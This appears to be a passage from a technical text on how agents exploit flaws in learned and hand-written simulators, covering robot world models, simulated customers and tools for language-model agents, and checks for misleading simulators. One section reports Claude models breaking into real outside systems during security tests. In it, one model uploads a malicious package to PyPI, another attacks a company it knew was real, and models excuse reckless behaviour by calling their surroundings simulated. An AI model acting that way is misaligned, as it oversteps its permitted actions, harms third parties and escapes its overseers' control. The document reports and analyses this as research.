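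Errors compound in hand-written simulators too, but a learned simulator also becomes less accurate as the policy improves. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *WoVR* that the policy's actions drift away from those in the recordings. The predicted images can also stop resembling any in the recordings. The error added at each step then grows, and the 1 mm limit no longer holds.

Luo and colleagues describe models that predict several steps at once, without feeding each prediction back in as input. But several steps are harder to predict than one.

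### Adding noise to the dream

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a scene based on the video game Doom. They recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then evolved a small controller entirely inside the second network's predictions, which they called a dream, and moved it to the actual game. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

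In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. It also had access to the predicting network's internal state, which made such exploits easier to find.

The defence used the fact that the second network outputs a probability distribution rather than a single prediction. Raising a setting called the temperature makes the sampled outcomes more random, so a trick that depends on one exact response works less reliably. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures:

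| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the game, slightly better than the controllers with nearly perfect dream scores. The first row isn't really exploitation, because at that temperature the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn in the dream.

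This noise affects the whole dream, including the parts the model predicts well, and an artefact that doesn't depend on exact timing can survive it. Too much noise also lowered the score. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature by testing every controller in the actual game, which is harder with a robot.

Newer systems also use noise to reduce compounding errors. Jiang and colleagues slightly blur the earlier frames when they train their video model, so that it handles its own imperfect output better. This doesn't make the simulated world more random.

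### Ensembles

Kurutach and colleagues, in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018), trained several networks on the same recordings. Networks that start from different random weights should agree where data are plentiful and tend to disagree where data are scarce. The method works as follows:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and add the new transitions to the recordings.
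2. Fit several networks to the recordings, each from a different random start.
3. Generate rollouts in which a randomly chosen network predicts each step, and use them to improve the policy.
4. From time to time, score the policy in each network separately. Continue while most of the scores are rising, and otherwise return to step 1.

When an agent trains on an ensemble of learned networks, an exploit that works in only one of them earns little reward. In the paper's experiments, training with a single model tended to fail, while the ensemble matched the best existing methods with much less real data. The paper also suggests sending the agent to places where the networks disagree, to collect data that would resolve the disagreement.

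Disagreement among networks measures a lack of data, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes from randomness in the world. Networks trained on thousands of tosses of a fair coin will all predict heads with a probability of about one half, so they agree even though the outcome is uncertain.

Ensembles miss errors that all their members share, and members can share errors because they learn from the same recordings. Suppose that in every recording the robot's hand grips a box properly before the arm goes up. Each network may learn that the box rises whenever the arm does, and all of them will then predict that an empty hand can lift it. Adding networks wouldn't help, but adding a few recordings of failed grasps might.

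### Short rollouts

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, gave errors less time to compound:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and store the transitions.
2. Fit a model, in practice an ensemble, to everything in the store.
3. Pick stored states at random and, from each, let the current policy act in the model for a few steps.
4. Improve the policy using these short rollouts, then repeat.

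In the last column of the table of compounding errors, stopping each rollout after five steps keeps the error to 6 mm instead of more than a metre. The policy still practises every part of the task, because the rollouts start from points throughout whole recorded episodes. The researchers' worst-case analysis was so pessimistic that it favoured using no model-generated data, so they justified the method by measuring how accurate the model's predictions were in practice. The method matched the final performance of the best model-free methods and needed less real data than earlier model-based ones. A later extension, *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), adapts the rollouts to the model's uncertainty.

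Short rollouts don't protect against an error that produces a reward immediately, such as a box that jumps into the robot's hand in a single step. A false reward in one rollout can also affect others, because when a rollout stops, the algorithm estimates the value of the final state from what it has learned in other rollouts. After a false success, it can overestimate the value of the states leading up to that success, and therefore of other rollouts that stop in those states.

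### Penalties for the unfamiliar

Both of these methods go back to the real environment for more data. In *offline* reinforcement learning the agent has only a fixed set of recordings, so it can't test a doubtful prediction. Two algorithms from 2020, MOReL and MOPO, make the agent avoid such predictions. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how MOReL works in practice:

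1. Fit an ensemble to the recordings.
2. For each state and action in a rollout, find the largest distance between any two networks' predictions.
3. If it exceeds a threshold, move the rollout to an extra state called HALT, which has a negative reward and no way out.
4. Train the policy in this altered model.

The reward in HALT has to be low enough to deter the agent from entering it. In the puck task, the agent loses a point at each step until the puck reaches the target, so if HALT carried no penalty, the agent could gain by entering HALT as fast as possible. A 2026 successor, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ends the rollout at the edge of the familiar region with no further reward, which would need care in a task like this one.

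MOPO lets the rollout continue but subtracts a penalty from each reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u measures the model's uncertainty, usually from disagreement among the models in an ensemble, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a familiar grip has a predicted reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while an odd grip has a predicted reward of 3 and an uncertainty of 2. With λ = 2, the adjusted rewards are 0.8 and −1, and the agent chooses the familiar grip. With λ = 0.5, they are 0.95 and 2, and the agent chooses the odd grip.

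Ideally, u would be the model's true error, but *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that nobody can calculate that without knowing the real transition model. Like ensembles, both algorithms therefore miss shared errors. They can also rule out good behaviour because it is unfamiliar. According to *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020), MOReL's guarantee is weaker if the best policy in the real environment would soon reach HALT.

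Researchers now use similar ideas with video models. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores imagined rollouts for hallucination to limit how much unreliable ones affect the policy.

### Minecraft from recordings alone

Many recent world models are large video generators that respond to actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used one to train Dreamer 4, an agent that looks for diamonds in Minecraft. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond. Dreamer 4's predecessor, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to find them with up to 100 million steps of play. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play without playing the game itself.

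The model first learned to predict video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards. Finally, reinforcement learning inside the model improved the policy. Across 1,000 one-hour test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on the general vision-language model Gemma 3 made the pickaxe in 11% and found no diamonds.

Dreamer 4 combines several older defences. Its rollouts start from recorded moments, the model receives slightly noisy versions of past frames, and the policy is penalised for departing from the behaviour it learned by imitation. Hafner and colleagues also tried to keep the model from predicting success too often. Half of the data in the later phases came from stretches in which players completed a task. The researchers trained the policy to imitate these stretches but left them out of the video predictor's training.

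A person tested Dreamer 4's model by trying 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall, and completed 14. In Oasis, a rival model, the figure was 5, partly because Oasis filled in large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

### Boxes that jump into the hand

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a humanoid robot to lift a box by its handle. The policy learned from scratch inside a video model, without demonstrations, and it exploited errors in the model's physics. In one case, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it as if pulled by an "invisible force".

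The researchers ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded the results and retrained the model. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. In rollouts after the retraining, the box no longer jumped or slid. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 for a policy that imitated people. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, succeeded only once after training in the same retrained model. It had also earned less reward in the model, so its failures on the robot may be due more to poor learning than to exploitation.

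Other video models have similar faults. Jiang and colleagues show a grasp that succeeds in the model but fails when the real robot makes the same movements. Objects also disappeared during long rollouts unless the model kept the first frame as a reference. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) reports in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* that, in tests, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

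The network that supplies the reward can be wrong too. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave high scores to videos in which the scene had barely changed. An agent trained on such scores could exploit these scoring errors even if the simulated physics were accurate.

### Results in the model and on hardware

Jiang and colleagues started from policies that already imitated demonstrations and still saw signs of exploitation. In an experiment whose target environment was LIBERO, a set of robot tasks in a hand-written simulator, success in the video model kept rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. The gap narrowed when they updated the model with recordings of the improved policy.

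The source of the data mattered more than the amount. The trained policies succeeded in 77.5% of tests with 2,500 recordings of the original policy, and in 82.5% with 1,500 of those recordings plus 1,000 recordings of the improved policy. Starting some rollouts near the moments where the original policy tended to fail accounted for 2.8 percentage points of the 82.5%.

The full method also worked on physical robots, where average success rose from 51% to 80% on a Franka arm and from 16% to 29% on the less precise Piper arm. A rival method without these safeguards reached 65% on the Franka and 19% on the Piper, though it also used a different video model. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to longer tasks by starting rollouts from the recorded beginning of each stage. Success at packing a phone, a four-stage task, rose from 30% to 75% on a real robot.

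In *World-Gymnast*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared a learned simulator with a hand-written one. They took a policy trained on demonstrations and trained it further in either a video model or SIMPLER, a hand-written simulator of the same type of robot. The table gives success rates on the real robot, mostly from 50 trials each.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Further training in SIMPLER | Further training in the video model |
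|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

Training in the video model gave better results on three of the four tasks, even though the SIMPLER training included copies of the test scenes and the video-model training didn't include these tasks. The rewards also differed. GPT-4o judged each video a success or a failure, while SIMPLER gave credit for partial progress because the starting policy rarely finished a task in SIMPLER. Because the table compares two complete training methods, it can't show which simulator had the better physics, but it does show that an imperfect video model can be the better place to train.

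Other researchers use video models only to test policies. The Gemini Robotics Team compared a model's predictions for eight policies with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated how often they succeeded. More often, video models overestimate success. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were on the real robot. The baseline in *DreamTrue* (2026) showed failed grasps as successful. A line fitted to its results predicts about 18% success for a policy that succeeds 10% of the time in the hand-written simulator used as ground truth. The improved model cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

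*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the closest match between predicted and real success rates, using a model that also learns how attempts fail. Across six policies and 540 real runs, the correlation was 0.983. But the model received the actions the robot had actually taken, so the policies never responded to its images and couldn't choose actions that led to its errors. None of the six had trained in the model either. A policy that had might have learned to exploit errors that this test doesn't reveal.

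### Learned and hand-written simulators compared

A learned simulator with no safeguards is probably easier to exploit than a hand-written one. A physics engine with the wrong friction still moves a puck continuously and does not disturb it until something touches it. A video model learns such regularities only from its recordings and can break any of them in an unfamiliar situation. No experiment has compared the two kinds of simulator using the same amount of training in each, and the exploits of physics engines described earlier were just as extreme.

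| | Hand-written simulator | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Typical errors | Wrong numbers, missing effects, numerical faults | Objects that jump, vanish or move untouched |
| Where they occur | Wherever the faulty rule applies | Mostly where recordings are scarce |
| How to repair them | Find and change the rule or number | Record what really happens there and retrain |
| Sign of its own uncertainty | None by default | Disagreement or spread, often too small |

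Which kind is easier to repair depends on the fault. Turning off sliding in Habitat took one setting and fixed the problem everywhere, with no need to run a robot. Amigo and colleagues needed seven rounds on hardware, and retraining can't guarantee that the next policy won't find another gap. On the other hand, they didn't have to work out why the box jumped. Retraining can also correct structural errors, such as the behaviour of a soft handle, for which an engineer might not know the right equations. (A learned correction to a hand-written simulator combines the two approaches, as a later section explains.)

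Faults are also harder to detect in a video model. An engineer can check a physics engine for energy that comes from nowhere or for forces without contact, but a video model produces only images, so a person or another trained network has to inspect them.

The spread of a learned model's predictions can give some indication of its errors, though it tends to be too small. Amigo and colleagues measured the ratio of this spread to the actual error, which should be about 1 if the spread is a good guide. It was 0.67 for their large video model and 0.28 for a small one, which they call "confidently wrong". Policies trained with the small model as the simulator failed in every real trial on all three robots.

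## Do simulated users and tools mislead language-model agents?

A language model can also serve as a learned simulator, producing text instead of video. Companies want agents that can change a flight or process a return by talking to a customer and using the company's software. Practice with real customers is slow and mistakes are costly, so developers give the agent simulated tools and have a second language model play the customer.

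### A simulated help desk

τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, has 115 tasks set in a shop and 50 set at an airline. The model playing the customer receives written instructions, for example to return an air purifier without remembering the order number. The agent sees the company's policy, the customer's messages and whatever its tools return. The tools read and change a small database. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the expected result and awards 1 or 0. Developers can average these scores to test an agent, or use them as the reward in reinforcement learning. In training, another language model often grades the conversation instead.

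*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* gives examples of how each part can differ from reality. The table applies the paper's scheme to a help desk and adds the customer's behaviour and judgement.

| Part | In the simulator | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Clean English messages | Typing errors, other languages, faulty speech transcripts |
| Action | A few distinct tools | Many overlapping tools, some with misleading names |
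| Transition | Tools that work at once, and a cooperative customer | Timeouts, partial replies, and customers who get confused or annoyed |
| Reward | A check of the database, or a model's grade | Also delays, fees and the customer's own opinion |

The scheme counts only a tool's response as a transition. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) includes the user in the transition model as well, because the user's next message depends on what the agent has just said.

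A change in the language of users' requests is an observation gap that can cause failures. GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of tool calls when requests were in English and 28.5% when they were in Chinese. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often chose the right tool but filled in its fields in Chinese when the software expected English. An agent that trains only with English-speaking customers gets no practice at filling in English fields from requests in another language.

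### People in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with three separate groups each covering every task once. The participants followed the tasks' instructions, chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2 and then filled in a survey about it. The researchers ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer, including four trained specifically to imitate users or sound human.

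They summarise the comparison in a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100, the plain average of six scores. Four of them describe behaviour and combine measurements such as the share of messages that contain a polite phrase. Each measurement gets a score of

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, after sorting the tasks by difficulty. The sixth compares the simulator's survey answers with people's.

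The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 and the worst 46.9.

The simulators differed from people most in style. GPT-4o used three words or fewer in 1.0% of its messages, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give more information at once. In the air purifier task, one person typed just a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in complete sentences and finished in three turns.

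Simulated users expressed doubt too often in some cases and too rarely in others. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate. UserLM-8B, a model trained on real users' messages, hedged in 3.0% and used phrases of certainty in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people.

Fourth, simulated users and people react differently when something goes wrong. In one airline task, a person typed "Wrong reservation" twice after the wrong booking came up. When the agent told GPT-4o that a booking was for a different trip, GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway. Phrases that changed the request or approach appeared in 19.1% of GPT-4o's messages, compared with 8.4% of people's, though these figures cover all messages, not just responses to the agent's mistakes. If simulated customers apologise for an agent's mistakes, the agent is penalised less for them,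 and training does less to discourage them.

With human customers, the agent completed 63.6% of the tasks. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It did worse with the four specialised models than with humans, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following complicated instructions. Because people talked to only one agent, the study can't show whether simulators would rank several agents correctly.

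### Better models, worse customers

A more capable model isn't reliably a better simulator. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the newer Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 61.7. Claude-Opus-4 scored 59.2, slightly below the small, older Claude-3-Haiku. OpenAI's models were the exception, and their scores rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a typical person.

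Prompting for realism didn't solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This test used one prompt and one model, so a better prompt might still work.

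The index measures fidelity more than predictivity. For example, one of its style measurements is the share of messages containing a long dash, which probably makes little difference to an agent. Claude-3.7-Sonnet has one of the lowest scores, 60.3, but when it simulated the user, the agent's success rates differed from those with people by only 8.1 percentage points on average, the same as the difference between groups of people. GPT-5.1 ranks fourth on the index, but its gap was 17.2 points. For forecasting success rates, this gap, which is one component of the index, is more useful than the overall score.

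The human data also have a weakness, because the researchers kept only the conversations that a GPT-5 judge passed for good role-playing. In a trial on 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If the judge tended to remove confused or careless customers, the real gap is larger than the study found.

The rewards also differed from people's judgments. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. The participants aren't always right, since a customer may be pleased with a refund that company policy forbids. Using a model as the judge instead introduces other errors. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's length.

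### Which customers the simulation gets wrong

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 participants in most groups. The agent was GPT-4o. The researchers chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, so that the agent's average success rate with a simulated customer was 50%.

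With white speakers of Standard American English (SAE), the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost exactly the simulated average. With Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), it succeeded 39.4% of the time, and with those aged 55 or over, a group of only 22 people, 33.4%. The average gap between simulated and human success rates, taken level by level, was 11.7 points for SAE and 20.3 for AAVE. Among adults under 35, the gap was largest for AAVE speakers and Indian participants, at 18.9 points each, followed by Nigerians at 17.6, Kenyans at 15.6 and SAE speakers at 13.0.

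Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulation makes the hardest tasks look harder than they are. The agent never completed these tasks with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Some of this gap is probably luck, because the researchers sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 15% has a 44% chance of failing all five. Choosing the lowest scores selects for bad luck, which is the reverse of the optimizer's curse. This selection effect can't explain the differences between dialects, since the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results.

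The agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

### Training with simulated users

These two studies concern testing, where an inflated score misleads the developer but doesn't show how training with simulated customers affects an agent. Suh and colleagues studied that effect directly by training copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users and having people compare the results.

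One simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a user. Another was the same model after further training on the user messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Everything else stayed the same, including the two language models whose grades served as the reward. Afterwards, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing, such as a blog post, with two of the assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each of at least five turns.

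| Test | Before training | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the WildChat simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade when talking to the role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Grade when talking to the WildChat simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| How often people preferred it to the original assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's grade by 20 points in that simulator, but people liked the result no better than the original. People preferred the assistant trained on the WildChat simulator 57.3% of the time. The role-player gave both trained assistants practically the same grade, so its responses would not have steered training towards the one people preferred. This isn't quite model exploitation, because the role-player didn't rank the two in the wrong order.

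A larger WildChat simulator helped significantly, but a larger role-playing model didn't. On a benchmark of real users' requests, the WildChat simulator's advantage was 12.9 percentage points for creative writing but not significant for mathematics or coding. Mathematics and coding tasks usually have a right answer, so the user's reactions may matter less.

This result seems to conflict with the User-Sim Index. UserLM-8B, which was trained in much the same way as the WildChat simulator, scored only 62.0 on the index, below most role-playing models. The tasks may explain the difference, since a τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions, while a person writing a blog post can change course freely. Suh and colleagues also used a larger model.

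In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) found much smaller differences. They also trained their simulator on WildChat, but before each message it writes a private rating of the assistant's last reply, and this rating can serve as the reward. Training with this simulator raised a small assistant's score on the same benchmark from 28.8% to 41.4%. Training with a role-playing simulator and a separate judge produced a score of 39.8% and took more than twice the computation. They didn't test these assistants with people.

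In 909 conversations from *SimulatorArena* (2025), a study of assistants that help with mathematics and documents, the correlation between simulators' ratings and people's was about 0.4 for simulators trained on WildChat and between 0.24 and 0.34 for role-playing simulators. Even at 0.4, an assistant has plenty of room to score well with the simulator without satisfying a person.

Neither experiment trained an agent to use tools, and Suh and colleagues leave tasks like τ-bench's to future work. So for customer-service agents, the evidence that simulated users are misleading comes from testing, and any harm to training is inferred.

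### Tools that invent their answers

*Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) describes two ways to imitate a tool. Developers can write a program that works on a small database, as in τ-bench, where a cancelled order stays cancelled, but this usually takes a lot of manual work. It takes less work to have a language model make up the tool's reply. In *PhGPO* (2026), the model receives the tool's name, the agent's inputs, the user's request and a shortened history, and writes something that looks like real output. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) trains agents on such replies without access to the real system.

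Suppose an agent looks up an order using a number it has made up. A real database would return an error, but a language model simulating one might describe an order because it is meant to produce a plausible reply. Because it has also read the customer's request, it might even describe the order the customer wants. The agent would then earn its reward and learn to guess order numbers. If the simulator is given a shortened history, it could also show an order as active after it was cancelled early in the conversation.

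*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses one small model to play both the tools and the customer, and argues that the simulator doesn't have to reproduce the world perfectly. It cites ZeroSearch, in which agents learned to search using results made up by a language model. With a 7-billion-parameter model producing the results, the agents did about as well as with a real search engine, and with a 14-billion-parameter model they could do better. But search may be unusually easy to train with made-up results, because an agent can learn to write good queries and read critically even if the documents are fictional. An agent that issues refunds has to match each one to an order that exists.

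The quality of the invented replies is also hard to judge if another language model checks them, since it may accept the same mistakes. *EnvSimBench* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the replies with the output of real programs.

### Missing errors and delays

Simulated tools often fail too rarely or in the wrong way. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulations of 14 tools from the workplace software Lark with records of 50 real uses, half of which had failed. A simulator based only on the tools' documentation returned generic error messages where the real server returned specific codes, so an agent trained with it couldn't learn to respond to those codes.

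Agents trained with reliable tools can struggle when the tools' replies change. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), agents trained to imitate recorded solutions tended to carry on as before when a tool's reply pointed them to a different value or tool. Agents trained by reinforcement learning adapted better. Both kinds did worse when a tool returned nothing, and both seldom gave up when an error made the task impossible. The researchers saw the same patterns after replacing a simulated distance calculator with a real mapping service and retraining the agents, presumably because the real service also worked nearly all the time during training.

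Developers can add failures deliberately, but they have to choose which ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tests agents with seven kinds of fault, and 90% of the faults are visible to the agent as timeouts, server errors, usage limits or lost connections. *Bench2Robust* (2026) makes 40% of tool calls fail, a deliberately severe rate, and 17% of all calls fail silently, for example by returning outdated or false information. A silent failure gives the agent no cue to try again, so practice with timeouts alone is unlikely to prepare an agent for silent failures.

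Too many failures can also get in the way of learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made up to 10% of tool calls fail during training and then tested the agents with tools that always worked. Results held steady up to a failure rate of 5% and got worse at higher instability. The test measured only the cost of such practice, because the agents had no failures to recover from. (A later section covers training on varied tools.)

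Simulated delays also need realistic consequences. Suppose a payment tool charges a customer's card but times out before confirming it. If a timeout in the simulator always means that the charge failed, the agent learns to repeat the call, which in reality charges the customer twice. And if simulated tools answer instantly and for free, the agent has no reason to avoid unnecessary calls.

### Real systems mistaken for simulations

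Agents can also treat a real system as a simulated one. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning during the incident mostly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each tool output on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions. A sincere mistake may not explain the behaviour, because stronger hints that the systems were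 real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often without significantly changing what it did. Only an unambiguous statement stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic found no definitive root cause. It says that its models may be biased towards concluding that they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, as they were in those cases. Such excuses became less common as training went on.

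## How can you tell whether a simulator is misleading?

Real trials are the most convincing test of a simulator but also the most expensive, so it makes sense to start with cheaper checks. The first checks need only the simulator, the next use existing recordings, and only the last require new trials.

### Checks inside the simulator

A score above the theoretical best proves that something is wrong. If the target in the puck task is 60 cm away, out of the arm's reach, the puck has to glide into the circle and stop there. It arrives earliest when it is struck just hard enough to stop at the far edge of the circle, after 65 cm. With a friction coefficient of 0.10, that puck needs 18 steps to enter the circle, so no policy can have a value above about −15.2. To score −10, a policy would have to get the puck there within about 11 steps, which the simulator's own friction rule doesn't allow.

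This bound relies on the simulator's friction coefficient, so it can't detect an error in that coefficient. It also misses any exploit that stays below the bound, such as a spurious kick that sends the puck to the target at an ordinary speed.

Changing the time step often exposes numerical faults. The Euler error that Sims's swimmers exploited multiplies a vibrating part's energy by 1 + (ωh)² at each step, where ω is the part's angular frequency and h is the length of the step. If the part vibrates eight times a second (ω ≈ 50), its energy grows 145-fold in one second with a step of 2 milliseconds, 12-fold with 1 millisecond, and 1.6-fold with 0.2 milliseconds. A genuine way of swimming would hardly change between these step sizes. The engineer should test the same policy at every step size without retraining it, because retraining could find a new exploit. A step size that makes the simulation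 too slow for training may still be practical for a few test runs.

A stronger version of this test replaces the whole physics engine. In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) trained policies on several standard tasks in one engine and tested them in others. They repeated each combination of task and algorithm with 100 random seeds. The table gives the PPO algorithm's average scores on one task, in which a cart has to keep a pole balanced and the maximum score is 200. "Gym" refers to equations of motion that OpenAI's programmers wrote by hand for this task.

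| Trained in | Tested in Bullet | Tested in Gym | Tested in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 194.8 | 25.5 | 13.3 |
| Gym | 18.1 | 193.2 | 75.6 |
| ODE | 22.5 | 118.0 | 195.0 |

All three sets of policies look equally good in the engines they were trained in. On a similar task with a hinged pole, policies trained with the TD3 algorithm in MuJoCo scored 199 in MuJoCo and 112 in Bullet, while those trained in Bullet scored 182 in Bullet and 2.4 in MuJoCo. The paper concludes that MuJoCo is the best engine to transfer from and that nothing trained in Bullet generalises.

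Those conclusions about the engines may be too strong, because the experiments used existing versions of each task, which can also differ in masses, forces or the scaling of actions. The variation between seeds is more informative. The policies trained in ODE scored nearly the same there, with a standard deviation of 9.5, but in Gym the standard deviation was 66, although a majority of the policies still reached the maximum. So the same training produced some policies that depended on ODE's version of the task and others that didn't, and the ODE scores didn't show which were which. An engineer therefore has to test the particular policy that will go on the robot.

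Passing a test in a second simulator is weaker evidence than failing it, because physics engines share simplifications such as perfectly rigid bodies. The test can still be a useful filter. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (Collins, Howard and Leitner, 2018) describes a project that evolved behaviour for a NAO robot in one simulator and used a second to discard controllers that exploited unrealistic situations. The remaining controllers did better on the real robot, after a person had corrected an instability.

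The last check in this group is to change the simulator's parameters slightly. The strike aimed at 60 cm succeeds only if the friction coefficient is between about 0.092 and 0.109. If an engineer knows the coefficient only to within 10%, the high score is unreliable even if the simulator has no faults. The escorting policy scores about the same throughout that range.

A policy's collapse in simulation can also reveal a weakness that it has in reality. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, the hand-written simulator that *World-Gymnast* later used for comparison. A general-purpose robot policy called Octo-Base never succeeded at one task with the simulated arm's original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time after the researchers adjusted the colours to match the real arm. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive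 to the change. The researchers then covered the real arm in different gift-wrapping papers, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's.

### Replaying real actions

With a recording of a real robot, an engineer can start the simulator in the first recorded state, feed it the recorded actions and compare the two paths. Aljalbout and colleagues define the *replay error* as

replay error = (1/T) · sum over t = 1 … T of ‖ s_sim,t − s_real,t ‖²

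where T is the number of steps and s the state at each step. Errors carry over from one step to the next, so the result depends on the length of the recording. If the simulated puck gains 1 mm of error at every step, the replay error is 38.5 mm² after 10 steps and 858.5 mm² after 50. Comparisons make sense only between replays of the same length.

The pattern of a simulator's errors can be more useful than their average. Collins and colleagues compared a real Kinova arm with several simulators on the same movements, using 24 cameras that located the arm to within a millimetre. They left most simulator settings at their defaults. Each arm, real or simulated, also had a simple feedback controller, so the test wasn't a pure replay. When one joint had to turn 100 degrees, the simulated arm arrived about a second early with two versions of the Bullet engine in the simulator V-Rep, but followed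 the real arm closely in PyBullet, another program built on Bullet. In a longer movement, MuJoCo and the same two versions of Bullet matched the real arm best when it moved with gravity and built up error when it moved against gravity. An engineer would therefore look first at how the simulated motors handle a load.

A simulator can closely reproduce a recorded run and still have a serious fault, because the recorded actions are fixed, whereas a policy's actions depend on its observations. Suppose a gripper is 10 mm from its target and at each step the policy commands a move of k times the remaining distance. The simulated gripper moves at once, but the real one carries out each command a step late. An engineer records a cautious policy with k = 0.1 on the real gripper and replays its commands in the simulator. The simulated gripper is always one command ahead of the real one, so their positions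 never differ by more than 1 mm, and the difference shrinks as they approach the target.

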